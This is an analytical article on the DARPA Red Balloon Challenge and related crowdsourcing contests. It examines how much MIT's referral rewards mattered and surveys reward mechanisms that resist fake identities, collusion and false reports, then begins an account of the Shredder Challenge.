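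One false report came with a picture of a balloon over Brown University in Providence, Rhode Island. According to Scientific American's *Inflated Expectations*, the MIT team worked out that somebody had made the picture from a photograph on DARPA's website. But the log released by DARPA suggests that the team didn't rule out Providence immediately. At 5:38 pm it submitted nine correct locations and one in Providence. It tried Providence again at 5:53 and a location in New Jersey at 6:12, before completing the list with Atlanta at 6:52. The team only had to filter the reports down to a short list, because it could use DARPA's feedback to eliminate the remaining wrong locations.

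Georgia Tech used the feedback even more freely. Between 4:30 and 6:30 pm it submitted the same eight correct locations about twenty times, with different guesses for one of the two it was missing. One of these guesses was Royal Oak, Michigan, where somebody had put up a decoy balloon with a fake DARPA official. Hotz and the third-place team, Chris Rodriguez and Tara Chang, had Royal Oak in their best entries. Georgia Tech's best entry included Albany, New York, the subject of another faked photograph.

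Georgia Tech also checked reports by telephone, calling people who had reported a balloon or asking staff at nearby shops to look outside. Trewhitt wrote in Communications of the ACM that, as far as the team could tell afterwards, it never spoke directly to anyone who was lying. Calls may discourage liars, but they take longer than checking an IP address. Georgia Tech couldn't ask its members to help check sightings because rival teams were reading its Facebook group.

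By 5:38 pm, MIT and Georgia Tech together had the locations of all ten balloons. MIT was missing only the one in the Atlanta park. Two Georgia Tech members had driven there and seen it, and their team had submitted its location before 4 pm. Georgia Tech was missing two balloons, both of which MIT had. The teams could have finished more than an hour earlier if they had shared what they knew, but the contest paid only the first team to submit all ten.

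## How much the referral rewards contributed to the balloon result

Georgia Tech found nine of the ten balloons without paying anybody. MIT found all ten and had about three times as many members. If MIT's rewards decided the contest, it was because they brought in those extra members or persuaded somebody to report the tenth balloon.

MIT paid both finders and recruiters, and either payment could have been why it won. To measure what the recruiters' shares added, the team could have promised them to a random half of its new members and only the finder's payment to the other half, then compared how many people each half recruited. But the team was trying to win and made everyone the same offer. Pickard and colleagues accept that comparisons with other teams are limited because DARPA didn't design the contest as an experiment. They base their case for the rewards on tweets, how often recruitment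 stopped, and how far away the recruits lived.

### Tweets about five teams

Pickard and colleagues searched about 100 million tweets from the month around the contest for mentions of five leading teams. George Hotz and the Geocachers each set off a burst of tweets by announcing their entry to an existing audience, but the bursts soon faded. Georgia Tech's charity appeal attracted few tweets. Within a couple of days of starting, the MIT team drew about as many tweets as Hotz, despite his large following, and the tweets continued until the contest ended.

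Tweets about MIT fell after the contest ended, even though the press was reporting its win. Pickard and colleagues conclude that the rewards had produced most of the tweets, rather than MIT's name or the news coverage. People tweeting their personal links for money would have stopped because the links were now worthless, but people tweeting because they enjoyed the hunt would have stopped then too. Most approaches were also used by only one team, so the tweet count cannot separate the effect of the rewards from the effects of other differences between the teams.

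MIT also benefited from timing. *Reflecting on the DARPA Red Balloon Challenge*, by Tang and colleagues, reports that DARPA's contest website got about 1,000 hits a day until the *New York Times* ran a story on 30 November, and about 20,000 a day afterwards. MIT's website went up three days after the story, whereas Georgia Tech had done much of its recruiting when few people knew about the contest. Tang and colleagues say, however, that the causes of the difference in team size are hard to determine.

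### Dead ends and distant recruits

In MIT's recruitment trees, 56 per cent of people recruited nobody. Pickard and colleagues compare this with 91 per cent in the newsletter campaign, which also rewarded referrals. *Branching Dynamics of Viral Information Spreading* (Iribarren and Moro, 2011) describes how that campaign worked in eleven European markets. People entered their friends' addresses in a web form and got a chance to win a laptop for each friend who clicked the link in the resulting e-mail. If a recommendation won the draw, both the sender and the recipient got the prize.

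The two percentages cover different groups of people. The newsletter figure leaves out everyone who started a tree, all of whom had recruited somebody, but MIT's figure appears to include them. If the newsletter figure included them too, it would be 70 per cent.

In 2011 Langley Castle, a hotel in the north of England, ran a contest with nearly the same payment rule as MIT's. It offered £1,000 for finding each of five "knights", three in parks and two on Google's online maps. The finder's recruiter got £500, the recruiter's recruiter £250, and so on. *Homophily and the Speed of Social Mobilization* (Alstott, Madnick and Velu, 2014) reports that 1,089 people registered and 152 of them recruited at least one other person.

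The table compares the three campaigns, leaving out people who joined alone and recruited nobody. *The limits of social mobilization* (Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues, 2013) reports 611 such people for MIT. Apart from MIT's 56 per cent, the figures are calculated from the published totals.

| | MIT balloon team | Langley Castle | Newsletter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for recruiting | Shares up the chain | Shares up the chain | Chance of a laptop |
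| Who counts as recruited | People who signed up | People who signed up | People who got a recommendation |
| Average people per tree | 16 | 19 | 4 |
| Recruited nobody, including tree starters | 56% | 85% | 70% |
| Recruited nobody, excluding tree starters | about 60% | 89% | 92% |

A much larger share of Langley's members than MIT's recruited no one, so referral rewards alone don't explain why so many of MIT's members recruited others. Langley took registrations for a month, while MIT took them for about three days during a burst of national publicity, but the contests differed in too many other ways to tell which difference mattered.

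The newsletter comparison is also uneven because MIT's data left out people who ignored an invitation, while the newsletter data counted everyone who received a recommendation, even if they did not subscribe. This makes MIT's dead-end rate look better than it was. MIT's trees were still four times as large, even though they included only people who had signed up, so its campaign clearly spread further. But both campaigns paid for referrals, so the comparison cannot show how far MIT's would have spread without payment.

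Dodds and colleagues paid participants nothing in their e-mail searches, and drop-out rates were 60 to 68 per cent for most targets. MIT's drop-out rate was about 60 per cent, counted only among people who had already joined.

The evidence on distance is no stronger. MIT's recruits lived farther from their recruiters than the friendship model used by Pickard and colleagues predicted. The difference was far too large to be explained by chance, but the rewards may not have caused it. To learn whether paid recruiters try harder to reach distant friends, researchers would need to compare them with unpaid recruiters spreading the same news.

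### What the branching factor measures

MIT's branching factor of 0.80 looks close to the tipping point, but it follows directly from the number of trees. Because each tree has one fewer recruit than it has people, the average for n people in t trees is

(n − t)/n = 1 − t/n

For MIT this is 1 − 845/4,400, or about 0.81. Leaving out the 611 people who joined alone and recruited nobody gives 1 − 234/3,789, or about 0.94. That is close to the other published figure, 0.93. Both calculations only restate the share of people who joined without a recruiter.

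The average number of recruits per participant doesn't show whether recruitment is growing. If one person recruits three people, each of them recruits three more, and so on until there are 121 people, recruitment triples with every generation and the average is 120/121, or 0.99. The average is also 0.99 if one person recruits 120 people who recruit nobody, although recruitment has then stopped. Langley's average with everyone included was 0.86, higher than MIT's, even though far fewer of its participants recruited anyone.

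Pickard and colleagues compare MIT's figure of 0.94 with the newsletter's 0.26 sign-ups per recruiter. In Iribarren and Moro's data, the corresponding figure is 0.246, which is the number of further people the average recipient contacted, not sign-ups per recruiter. About 8.3 per cent of recipients passed the message on, to an average of 2.96 people each. The newsletter's figure would be 0.77 if it were calculated in the same way as MIT's.

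A better test is whether each generation of recruits was larger than the last. Pickard and colleagues say that recruitment ended because the team had found the balloons. But Rutherford and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on the earlier paper, report that after a large first burst from the MIT team, recruitment was "well below the tipping point" and the recruitment trees steadily died out. That result understates how much people would have recruited with more time, since somebody who joined on Saturday afternoon had only a few hours. Still, the evidence suggests that MIT depended on a steady supply of people who joined without a recruiter.

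### People who found a balloon first

In *Bursting a Few Balloons Regarding the Famous DARPA Red Balloon Challenge*, Madnick (2022) argues that many finders weren't looking for balloons. The attendant beside each balloon handed out certificates giving its exact coordinates. Passers-by who had never heard of the contest could ask what was going on, look it up online, see that MIT was sharing its prize, and join. Members of the MIT team had noticed that some winners joined after the contest began and reported a balloon almost immediately.

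This evidence comes from conversations, and Madnick gives no count. Some of these people may have heard about the team from a friend days earlier and signed up only once they had something to report. Nobody systematically interviewed the finders to learn whether they had heard about the team before they saw a balloon. Madnick recommends doing such interviews in future contests.

Other accounts support his argument. Trewhitt wrote in Communications of the ACM that Georgia Tech got most of its tips this way. According to Rutherford and colleagues, people outside any chain of recruiters reported five of MIT's ten balloons, so nobody could have earned a referral reward for those five.

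Referrals may still have helped with some of them. MIT's website had about 100,000 visitors but only 4,400 sign-ups, which means many more people knew about the team than appear in its referral trees. A finder might have seen a member's tweet and later gone straight to the website. Because finders received $2,000 with or without a recruiter, they had no reason to go back and look for the member's referral link.

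Pickard and colleagues also argue that the rewards would matter even if people found the balloons by chance. A finder could report to MIT, report to another team, or try to win alone. Someone who hadn't prepared was unlikely to find the other nine, and Georgia Tech offered finders no money, so MIT was an attractive choice. This could explain why MIT heard about the balloon in Katy, Texas, and Georgia Tech didn't. But the argument only supports paying finders, because a passer-by who already had the coordinates would have preferred $4,000 and no referral rewards.

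The recruiters' shares need a separate defence. Tang and colleagues argue that these shares gave members, including those abroad, a reason to spread the word. At most five of the finders came through a recorded chain, but because DARPA paid only for all ten balloons, MIT could have lost the contest without any one of those finders, unless someone else had reported the same balloon. MIT received 30 to 40 accurate reports, an average of three or four per balloon, so it may have had other reports to use.

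Madnick's point matters most for other uses of the method. Some people have proposed using it to find runaway children or criminals, who would be harder to identify than a balloon with an attendant carrying a certificate. If the balloon hunt was quick mainly because the balloons were easy to notice, we can infer little from it about how long such a search would take.

### Simulating the hunt

Rutherford and colleagues asked whether word of mouth could have produced the result without help from the mass media. They divided the continental United States into squares of one kilometre, using census data, and simulated a search that began at MIT. It works like this:

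1. Each new recruit looks for balloons within two kilometres.
2. The recruit tells 400 "passive" people, who will report a balloon but won't recruit anyone.
3. The recruit also brings in some active recruits. The number varies widely, with an average of 0.89.
4. Of every eight people a recruit contacts, 5.5 on average are friends for whom distance matters, mostly people nearby. The other 2.5 could live anywhere in the country.
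5. Each active recruit waits before doing the same. The waiting times, taken from the newsletter campaign, average 1.5 days with a standard deviation of 5.5 days. Half of the recruits act within about ten hours, but a few take more than a month.

In 500 simulated searches for the real balloon locations, 89 per cent found all ten balloons, and the other 11 per cent ran out of recruits first. The median successful search took 2.3 days, close to the 48 hours between the start of MIT's recruiting and its win. Including the failed searches, about 55 per cent had not found every balloon after 2.3 days.

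The researchers conclude that the result was plausible without mass media, but close to the limit of what such a search can do. The searches needed at least 200 passive recruits per person and a search radius of two kilometres to have a reasonable chance of success. The main simulation used 400 recruits, an upper limit based on how many friends the most active Facebook users have. If each of the MIT team's 4,400 members had told 400 people, they would have reached 1.76 million before allowing for overlap, five times DARPA's estimate for the whole contest. Even 200 each would have meant 880,000. The 89 per cent success rate is therefore probably too optimistic.

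The model does not include payments, so it cannot show how much the rewards contributed. They could have affected how many people each member told, but nobody measured how many each would have told without the rewards.

The most useful recruiters seem to be people with many contacts, some of them far away. Friendships cluster in densely populated areas, so a search that starts at MIT can keep circulating around Boston unless such people carry it to the rest of the country. Rutherford and colleagues suggest paying extra for well-connected, distant or fast recruits.

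This seems to conflict with the e-mail experiment by Dodds and colleagues, in which participants in failed chains more often chose recipients because they had many friends. But those participants knew their target's job and location, so they could choose someone closer to the target. MIT's team didn't know where the balloons were, so it could only try to cover as much ground as possible.

In the simulation, balloons in sparsely populated places took more recruits to find, and searches were more likely to miss them. Rutherford and colleagues argue that very crowded areas can also be difficult because they offer more places to hide. They expect a target to be easier to find in Asbury Park, New Jersey, than in midtown Manhattan. However, they assumed rather than measured how quickly hiding gets easier as population rises.

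### When recruits reject the other side

Unlike a balloon hunt, some recruitment campaigns have an obvious political side. In *Impossible by Conventional Means*, Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues (2020) simulated one based on FiftyNifty, a 2017 project that tried to get people in all 50 states to contact their representatives. Each simulated search began with 1,000 Democrats in the Massachusetts county that includes MIT. The program chose recruits' home counties based on the number of Facebook friendships between counties. A search succeeded if it mobilised at least one person in every state.

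In the simulation, people always accept an invitation from someone on their own political side. They accept one from the other side with probability 1 − α, where α runs from 0 (no polarisation) to 1 (complete polarisation). The success rate fell steadily as α rose, and Wyoming, which is small and Republican, was the hardest state to reach.

Much of this fall follows from the assumptions. Each person invites 0.9 others on average, and in an evenly divided county about a quarter of them are on the other side. If they all refuse, each person recruits about 0.68 others on average, and one starting recruit leads to about three people in total instead of ten. Anything else that made a quarter of invitees refuse would have a similar effect. The researchers didn't estimate α for a real campaign, so the simulation cannot show how much polarisation would have harmed FiftyNifty.

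The result about where to start a search may be more useful. Searches did better when they started in states whose Facebook friendships were spread evenly across the country. Alaska was the best starting point and Delaware the worst, and the starting state's politics didn't explain the difference. When referral trees die out after a few steps, the first recruits largely determine which places a campaign reaches.

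### How quickly people recruited at Langley Castle

A contest with a deadline also needs recruits to join quickly. At Langley, Alstott and colleagues found an average gap of 6.7 days between a recruiter's registration and the recruit's. The curve that Pickard and colleagues fitted to MIT's sign-ups implies a gap of about nine hours. Much of this difference must come from the time available, because MIT's campaign lasted only three days.

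Alstott and colleagues modeled how likely a person who hadn't yet registered was to do so on a given day. Registration was fastest when young recruiters were paired with older recruits. Women recruited women faster than men recruited men, but same-gender pairs were not significantly faster than mixed pairs. People who first heard about the contest from the hotel joined fastest, and those who first heard from the media were among the slowest.

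Each generation of recruits also joined more slowly than the one before. The payment rule doesn't explain this, because a newcomer's possible payments are the same however many people are above them in the referral chain. Perhaps the later recruits' friends had already heard about the contest, or were less interested in it.

These results cover only people who joined, so they cannot show which invitations were most likely to succeed. The ages of both people were known for only 475 of the 941 pairs of recruiter and recruit. The researchers also warn that unmeasured differences, such as employment, could explain some of the effects.

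*Effect of Media Usage Selection on Social Mobilization Speed* (Wang, Madnick and colleagues, 2015) used the same records to compare the speed of recruitment through Facebook and e-mail. Over 80 per cent of participants who said how their recruiter had reached them named one of the two, and the contest website had made both easy to use. But people chose their own method, so any difference in speed could be due to the kind of people who use Facebook rather than to Facebook itself. Everyone at Langley also had the same reward offer, so neither study can show whether the money made people recruit faster.

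Recruits joined faster when they lived in the same city as their recruiter. This is a disadvantage in a nationwide search, because the people who join soonest tend to cover the same ground as their recruiters. The MIT rule did not directly correct this, since it paid the same share for a successful recruit however far away the recruit lived.

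## Fake identities and false reports in referral chains

An organiser who pays everyone in a referral chain needs to know that each member is a different person. The MIT rule rewarded people for adding fake identities to a chain, which is known as a Sybil attack.

### What an invented recruit is worth

Suppose Dev finds a balloon. If he reports it under his own name, he gets $2,000. If he first recruits an invented person, Eve, and reports the balloon as Eve, he collects the finder's $2,000 and the recruiter's $1,000. Two invented people bring his total to $3,500, and ten bring it to $3,998. With m invented people and a balloon worth v, he gets

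v(1 − 1/2^(m + 1))

Most of the extra money comes out of the genuine recruiters' rewards, because the invented people push those recruiters further from the finder. The table shows the effect in a chain where Ann recruited Ben, Ben recruited Carla and Carla recruited Dev.

| | Nobody cheats | Dev invents one person | Everyone invents one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | $2,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
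| Carla | $1,000 | $500 | $750 |
| Ben | $500 | $250 | $187.50 |
| Ann | $250 | $125 | $46.88 |
| Left for charity | $250 | $125 | $15.62 |

Recruiters can cheat too. If Carla alone adds an invented person between herself and Dev, she gets $1,500. But if everyone does the same, she gets less than she would in an honest chain.

The organiser never pays more than $4,000 for a balloon, so fake identities mainly harm recruitment. If every finder added enough invented people to the referral chain, genuine recruiters would get almost nothing, and the MIT rule would become a plain prize of nearly $4,000 for the finder.

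Madnick describes a case from the 2011 Langley Castle contest in Communications of the ACM. A husband found one of the hidden knights and, instead of reporting it himself, had his wife join as his recruit and report it. At the contest's rates, the couple would have received £1,500 rather than £1,000. The story came out because somebody interviewed the winners. Checking that the wife existed would not have prevented this, since she was a real person.

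Pickard and colleagues found no successful fake-identity attack in the MIT data. They suggest the contest may have been too short for people to notice the opportunity. However, a recruitment tree would not reveal a couple like the one at Langley. Five of MIT's ten balloons came from people outside any chain, which is better evidence that few people cheated. Each of those finders could have earned another $1,000 by recruiting a relative before reporting the balloon, but none did.

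### Why no rule can stop every kind of cheating

People can also cheat by merging, which researchers call collusion: several people in a chain pose as one to raise their joint payment. Under the MIT rule, Carla and Dev together get $3,000 if Dev reports the balloon, but only $2,000 if Dev tells Carla where it is and she reports it herself.

The MIT rule deters merging but not fake identities. Participants never gain by merging, because a merged group receives only what its member nearest the finder would have received anyway, and the other members' shares disappear.

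Tang and Zhang (2023) prove in *Collusion-proof And Sybil-proof Reward Mechanisms For Query Incentive Networks* that no reward rule can resist both fake identities and collusion while paying everyone in the successful chain. They assume that the rule pays only people in that chain, and that each payment depends only on the person's position and the chain's length.

Write p(k, n) for the payment to the person in position k of a chain of n people. The proof needs chains of only one, two and three:

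1. Someone alone in a chain must not gain by inventing a second person, so p(1,1) ≥ p(1,2) + p(2,2).
2. Neither person in a chain of two must gain by inventing a third, so p(1,2) ≥ p(1,3) + p(2,3) and p(2,2) ≥ p(2,3) + p(3,3).
3. Together, these conditions give p(1,1) ≥ p(1,3) + 2p(2,3) + p(3,3).
4. Three people must not gain by merging into one, so p(1,1) ≤ p(1,3) + p(2,3) + p(3,3).
5. Steps 3 and 4 can both hold only if p(2,3) is zero or less, so the middle person gets nothing.

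The middle person's payment counts twice in step 3 because either member of a two-person chain could have invented that person. The same argument works for longer chains.

Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2020), in *Sybil-proof Answer Querying Mechanism*, show that if the organiser is willing to pay some people nothing, the only rules that resist both kinds of cheating pay a fixed sum to the first person in the chain and another fixed sum to the finder. For example, Ann might get $1,000 and Dev $2,000, while someone who found the balloon without a recruiter would get $3,000. Ben and Carla would get nothing, so they would have no financial reason to pass the message on.

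### Paying distant finders less

An organiser who worries more about fake identities than about merging can make invented recruits unprofitable. Suppose each recruiter still gets half as much as the person they recruited. A finder who invents one recruit is then paid twice, once as the finder in a chain one person longer and again, at half that amount, as the recruiter. To remove the gain, the organiser must cut the finder's payment by at least a third for each extra person in the chain.

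Starting from $2,000, the highest payments that satisfy this condition are:

| People in the chain | Finder | Finder's recruiter | Next recruiter | Next recruiter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000 | | | | $2,000 |
| 2 | $1,333 | $667 | | | $2,000 |
| 3 | $889 | $444 | $222 | | $1,556 |
| 4 | $593 | $296 | $148 | $74 | $1,111 |

A lone finder who invents one recruit still gets $2,000, and one who invents two gets only $1,556.

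These payments are an example of the "double geometric" rule that Zhang and colleagues propose. It pays the person in position j of a chain of n

(1 − α)^(j − 1) × α^(n − j) × δ

where δ is the payment to a lone finder and α sets the recruiters' shares. In the table, δ is $2,000 and α is one third. If α is one half, everyone in a chain gets the same amount, so four people get $250 each. Zhang and colleagues show that this is the cheapest rule with their list of properties, provided that nobody may earn more than the finder. They assume that passing the message on costs nothing and leave out the cost of searching, so the cheapest rule may not offer enough to make anyone look.

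As the impossibility proof implies, people can gain under the double geometric rule by merging, which means reporting as one person. Two people who merge break even, but three can raise their joint payment from $1,556 to $2,000. A chain of ten could raise theirs from about $104 to $2,000, an almost twentyfold increase. Zhang and colleagues argue that people far apart in a chain would find this hard to organise.

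Dev has an easier way to get more money. As the fourth person in the chain he gets $593, but he can get $2,000 by ignoring Carla's link and joining directly, without inventing names or making a deal with anyone. The model used by Zhang and colleagues rules this out because people in it hear of the problem only through their recruiters and cannot go straight to the organiser, but anyone can join directly on a public website like MIT's.

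Any rule that pays everyone in the chain tempts finders either to invent recruits or to bypass real ones. Inventing a recruit is unprofitable only if the finder's payment is at least as large as the combined payments to the finder and the recruiter in a chain with one more person. Since the recruiter gets something, the finder's payment must then fall each time the chain grows, so the finder earns more by bypassing real recruits.

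MIT's choice looks better for a short contest with a public website. Finders who join directly leave their recruiters with nothing, and joining directly is easier and less dishonest than inventing a person. A rule that pays distant finders less would better suit a network that people can join only by invitation.

Tang and Zhang propose a compromise that allows a little of both kinds of cheating. With a budget of B, the person in position i of a chain of n gets

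B × α^(n − i)/(1 + α)^i

For each recruiter to get half of the next person's payment, α must be about 0.37. With a budget of $4,000, a lone finder then gets $2,928. Inventing one recruit raises this to $3,215, a gain of about 10 per cent, compared with 50 per cent under the MIT rule. Inventing two lowers it to $2,746. Two people lose money by posing as one, while three gain $182 between them. But the fourth person in a chain gets only $1,149 for finding the balloon, so it is still tempting to join directly instead of through a recruiter.

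### Making invented recruits a bad bet

The impossibility proof compares payments in chains that have already succeeded. But recruiters usually have to decide whether to invent people before they know if anyone below them will find the answer. If inventing people makes success less likely, it may not increase a recruiter's average reward, even though it would increase the reward in a chain that succeeds.

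The earliest model of payments in referral chains already had this property. Kleinberg and Raghavan introduced it in *Query Incentive Networks* (2005), four years before the balloon hunt. In their model, the organiser pays only the people it contacts directly. Those people promise part of the money to their own contacts, who do the same, and each person keeps the difference.

Suppose the organiser offers Ann $100 for an answer she doesn't have, and passing an answer back costs her $1. If she promises Ben $40, there might be a 20 per cent chance that he or someone below him has the answer, which gives her an expected profit of 0.2 × $59, or $11.80. If she promises $70, Ben can offer more to other people, and the chance might rise to 50 per cent. Her expected profit is then 0.5 × $29, or $14.50, so she does better by keeping less. In general, if she receives r, promises s and the chance of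 success is P(s), her expected profit is

(r − s − 1) × P(s)

The reward an organiser must offer depends on the branching factor, here the average number of people each participant can contact. Suppose one person in n has the answer, and the organiser wants some fixed chance of getting it. If the branching factor is above two, the necessary reward grows only with the logarithm of n. If it is between one and two, the reward grows with a power of n. *On Threshold Behavior in Query Incentive Networks*, by Arcaute, Kirsch and colleagues, describes this earlier result and extends it to a wider range of networks. For n equal to a million, the base-2 logarithm is about 20, whereas the square root, for example, is 1,000. These growth rates don't give the exact sum an organiser would need.

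The reward must be so high in sparse networks because every recruiter keeps a cut, and the money can run out before the question reaches anyone who can answer it. When the branching factor is below one, there are eventually no new people to ask, so no reward is enough if the answer is very rare. Arcaute and colleagues also show that an organiser who wants to be almost certain of an answer must offer a reward that grows with a power of n, even in a dense network.

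Chen, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Sybil-proof Mechanisms in Query Incentive Networks*, show that these fixed promises resist fake identities if the organiser chooses among several answers in a particular way. Someone with the answer already gets everything their recruiter promised, so they earn nothing more by inventing people. A recruiter who invents someone keeps two cuts and passes on a smaller promise, but they could have made that smaller promise without the fake identity and had already judged it less profitable.

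*Finding Red Balloons with Split Contracts* (Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) replaced fixed promises with percentages. The MIT rule is the version in which everyone uses a half. According to Chen and colleagues, percentages keep the cost of a fixed chance of success proportional to the logarithm of n for any branching factor above one. Near-certain success is still expensive. Percentages also leave the scheme open to fake identities, since a finder can invent a recruit and agree a split that gives the finder the whole reward.

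*On Bitcoin and Red Balloons* (Babaioff, Dobzinski and colleagues, 2011) limits the length of chains instead. The paper is mainly about Bitcoin, an electronic currency whose users' computers compete to authorise each payment and earn a fee. A user who learns of a payment therefore has a reason not to tell others, as does a balloon hunter when the prize includes no referral rewards.

Their "almost uniform" rule pays nobody if the successful chain has more than H people. Otherwise every recruiter gets the same amount, b, and a finder in position l gets

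a + (H − l + 1)b

where a is a basic prize. The total is always a + Hb.

Suppose the basic prize is $1,000, recruiters get $250 each and chains can have up to four people. A lone finder gets $2,000, and a finder who is fourth in a chain gets $1,250. If the lone finder invents one recruit, the finder's payment falls to $1,750, and the $250 recruiter's reward only brings the total back to $2,000.

A recruiter who invents a person gets a larger reward if the chain succeeds, but has fewer searchers. Suppose Ann starts a chain limited to four levels, everyone can tell three others, and each person who knows about the problem is equally likely to solve it. Ann can have 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 people below her. If she invents one person, that person takes up a level, so she can have only 3 + 9 = 12 real people below her, although she gets $500 instead of $250 when one of them succeeds.

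With 100 other people competing, her expected reward is about $84 if she recruits honestly, $71 if she invents someone, and $20 if she tells nobody. But with no outside competitors, she can guarantee herself $2,000 by telling nobody, while honest recruiting is worth only $294. The rule therefore works only if enough other people start chains.

Babaioff and colleagues combine two versions of the rule so that 14 starting people are enough and the expected total payout is at most three times the basic prize. They assume that everyone has the same number of contacts, but in real life the number varies widely. They also prove that when chains can have three or more levels, no rule can ensure that a person's best choice, whatever others do, is to tell all their contacts and invent no fake people.

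Bitcoin's digital signatures prevent a computer from removing the computers above it in the chain. A contest website has no such protection, and the fourth person in the example could gain $750 by joining directly.

Chen and colleagues propose a "direct-referral" rule that gives most of the money to the finder and the finder's own recruiter, and only a minimum payment to everyone further up. A recruiter can invent any number of people, but only one of those names can be the finder's direct recruiter. The organiser also pays less at deeper levels, so inventing a person moves the recruiter towards smaller rewards.

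In the simplest version, each person knows only one other, one person in n has the answer, and the organiser pays down to level h. The minimum payment is one unit. If the finder is directly below the person at level i, that person gets

nR(i + 1) + P(h − i − 1)

Here P(k) is the chance that at least one of k people has the answer, and R(i + 1) is the expected reward of the person at level i + 1 when nobody down to that level has the answer. A finder at level i gets one unit plus the sum of the direct-referral payments for levels i to h − 1.

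As printed, the formula gives nothing to someone who recruits a finder at the last level, which contradicts the paper's own minimum and leaves room for profitable cheating near the end of the chain. Setting that payment to one unit fixes both problems. With this correction, a minimum of $100, a limit of six levels and an answer that one person in ten has, the payments are:

| Level | Finder at this level | Direct recruiter at this level |
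|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,641 | $695 |
| 2 | $946 | $417 |
| 3 | $529 | $219 |
| 4 | $310 | $110 |
| 5 | $200 | $100 |
| 6 | $100 | |

A finder at level 1 who invents one recruit gets $695 + $946, the same $1,641. Inventing two recruits lowers the total to $1,046. The table also shows that a finder at level 4 would be strongly tempted to join directly, since they could get more than five times as much at level 1.

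On a single chain, the expected cost grows with n times the square of h. In a network with a branching factor above one, it grows only with the square of h, as long as the answer is rare enough. If everyone can tell two people, 20 levels (h = 20) cover about two million people, while the square of h is 400. Chen and colleagues show that this scheme is much cheaper than fixed promises or percentages when the organiser wants the highest possible chance of an answer.

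They also point out that their rule fails if people know the outcome in advance. In the example, suppose Ann is at level 1 and hears that a friend of her friend Ben has the answer. She gets the minimum of $100 if she recruits Ben honestly, but $200 if she puts an invented person between them. This could realistically happen, since some of the people who reported balloons to MIT apparently joined after finding one.

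### Who has a reason to check a report

An organiser can still receive false reports after solving the problem of fake identities. Members of the MIT team had to sort through these by hand. Recruiters might do this better because they sometimes know the people making the reports.

Naroditskiy, Rahwan and colleagues (2012), in *Verification in Referral-Based Crowdsourcing*, model a chain in which the recruiter of the person making a report can check it before passing it on. Suppose each person has a chance p of having the correct answer and a chance q of sending a false one. A fraction q/(p + q) of reports is then false. If checking costs c and the organiser charges a penalty F for passing on a false report, the recruiter has a reason to check when

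c < F × q/(p + q)

They count 124 of the 186 reports that MIT received as false, or two-thirds. Tang and colleagues put the number of accurate reports lower. With two-thirds false, if a check costs $30, the penalty has to be above $45. If only one report in ten were false, it would have to be above $300. The penalty has to be largest when false reports are rare, because a recruiter who skips the check is then unlikely to be penalized.

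The recruiter must also expect to earn enough to make checking worthwhile. A third of MIT's reports were true and a finder's recruiter got $1,000, so each report was worth about $333 to the recruiter on average. A recruiter who had to check every report would still have made money if each check cost less than that. But MIT offered only rewards and no penalties, so recruiters could leave the checking to the team and get the same $1,000 if the report was true.

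The model also gives a reason for MIT's choice of halves. Suppose finders pass a share s of the reward to their recruiters, who keep 1 − s of what they receive and pass on the rest. The finder's recruiter then keeps s(1 − s) of the total. This is 21 per cent if s is 0.3 or 0.7, and peaks at 25 per cent when s is one half. Halves therefore let the organiser cover the recruiter's checking costs with the smallest total reward. Naroditskiy and colleagues prove that varying the shares from level to level cannot improve on this if chains can be any length.

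This result applies to honest mistakes. The model assumes that people who send false reports don't respond to money, and it leaves out saboteurs who try to get false reports past the checks, though MIT faced both. A saboteur who invents a recruiter controls the person who is supposed to check the report, and Naroditskiy and colleagues accept that someone outside the chain would probably have to check it instead.

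Recruiters may also be unable to check reports. Someone in London who recruited a cousin in Memphis could telephone but couldn't go and look at the balloon. People who joined without a recruiter, including the finders of five of MIT's balloons, had nobody above them to check their reports. An organiser would also struggle to collect a penalty from volunteers, some of whom might refuse to recruit anyone if it could cost them money. Naroditskiy and colleagues suggest that on a permanent platform, a loss of reputation could replace a fine.

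### Identity checks and capped chains

Pickard and colleagues suggest dealing with fake identities through certified addresses, reputation ratings and even criminal prosecution. An organiser doesn't have to check everyone who joins, because only people in successful chains get paid. With ten balloons and a deepest tree of 14 levels, MIT would have had to check at most 140 of about 4,400 people.

Identity checks make it much harder to invent ten recruits, but they don't stop anyone from using a spouse or a friend. The organiser could refuse to pay a referral reward if the finder joined only minutes before reporting. That rule would have caught the Langley couple, unless the wife had joined earlier as a precaution. It would also deny payment to recruiters whose friends signed up only when those friends had something to report.

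Another remedy is to cap the number of people in a chain who get paid. If MIT had paid only the finder and the finder's recruiter, a cheat could have collected at most $3,000 instead of nearly $4,000. But a cheat could still profit from inventing one recruit, and the first invented recruit is worth the most. The cap also weakens Ben's reason to tell Carla, since he would earn nothing if she recruited Dev and Dev found the balloon.

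Smaller referral shares reduce the gain from inventing recruits. If each recruiter got a tenth of the next person's payment instead of half, one invented recruit would add $200 to the finder's $2,000, and any number of them would add less than $223. But Carla would get only $200 for recruiting Dev.

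## The Shredder and Tag Challenges: sabotage and moving targets

People who cheat in a referral chain want a larger share of the prize, but a rival may want to stop the crowd from winning it. In the balloon hunt, rivals sent the MIT team false reports. In DARPA's Shredder Challenge of 2011, they could destroy the crowd's work. The Tag Challenge of 2012 was difficult because its targets were people walking around large cities.

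### Five shredded documents

On 27 October 2011, DARPA posted images of shredded documents online as five puzzles. It offered $50,000 to the first team that could reassemble enough of the shreds to answer questions about the documents' contents. Most of the documents were handwritten, and the pieces were about half a centimetre long. The easiest puzzle had a couple of hundred pieces and the hardest had over 6,000. Almost 9,000 teams signed up, but only 70 completed even the easiest puzzle, according to Harris (2015), in *High-tech analysis of a 2011 DARPA Challenge*.

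DARPA wanted to know whether soldiers could read captured documents quickly enough to use them, and whether shredding protected America's own secrets. As Federal News Network pointed out during the contest, real waste paper would mix the shreds of many documents, so the contest was easier than the job it simulated.

A document in 6,000 pieces has about 18 million possible pairs, far too many for people to compare by eye. Otavio Good, a programmer from San Francisco, led the winning eight-member team, All Your Shreds Are Belong to U.S. The team wrote software that compared images of the pieces and suggested which might fit together, and a person checked each suggestion. The software could quickly discard millions of poor matches, leaving a person to judge whether the marks across a join formed a word, which people can often see at once. The team finished on 1 December, three days before the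 deadline, after about 600 hours of work. A married couple, both physicists, came second with a similar mixture of software and human judgement.

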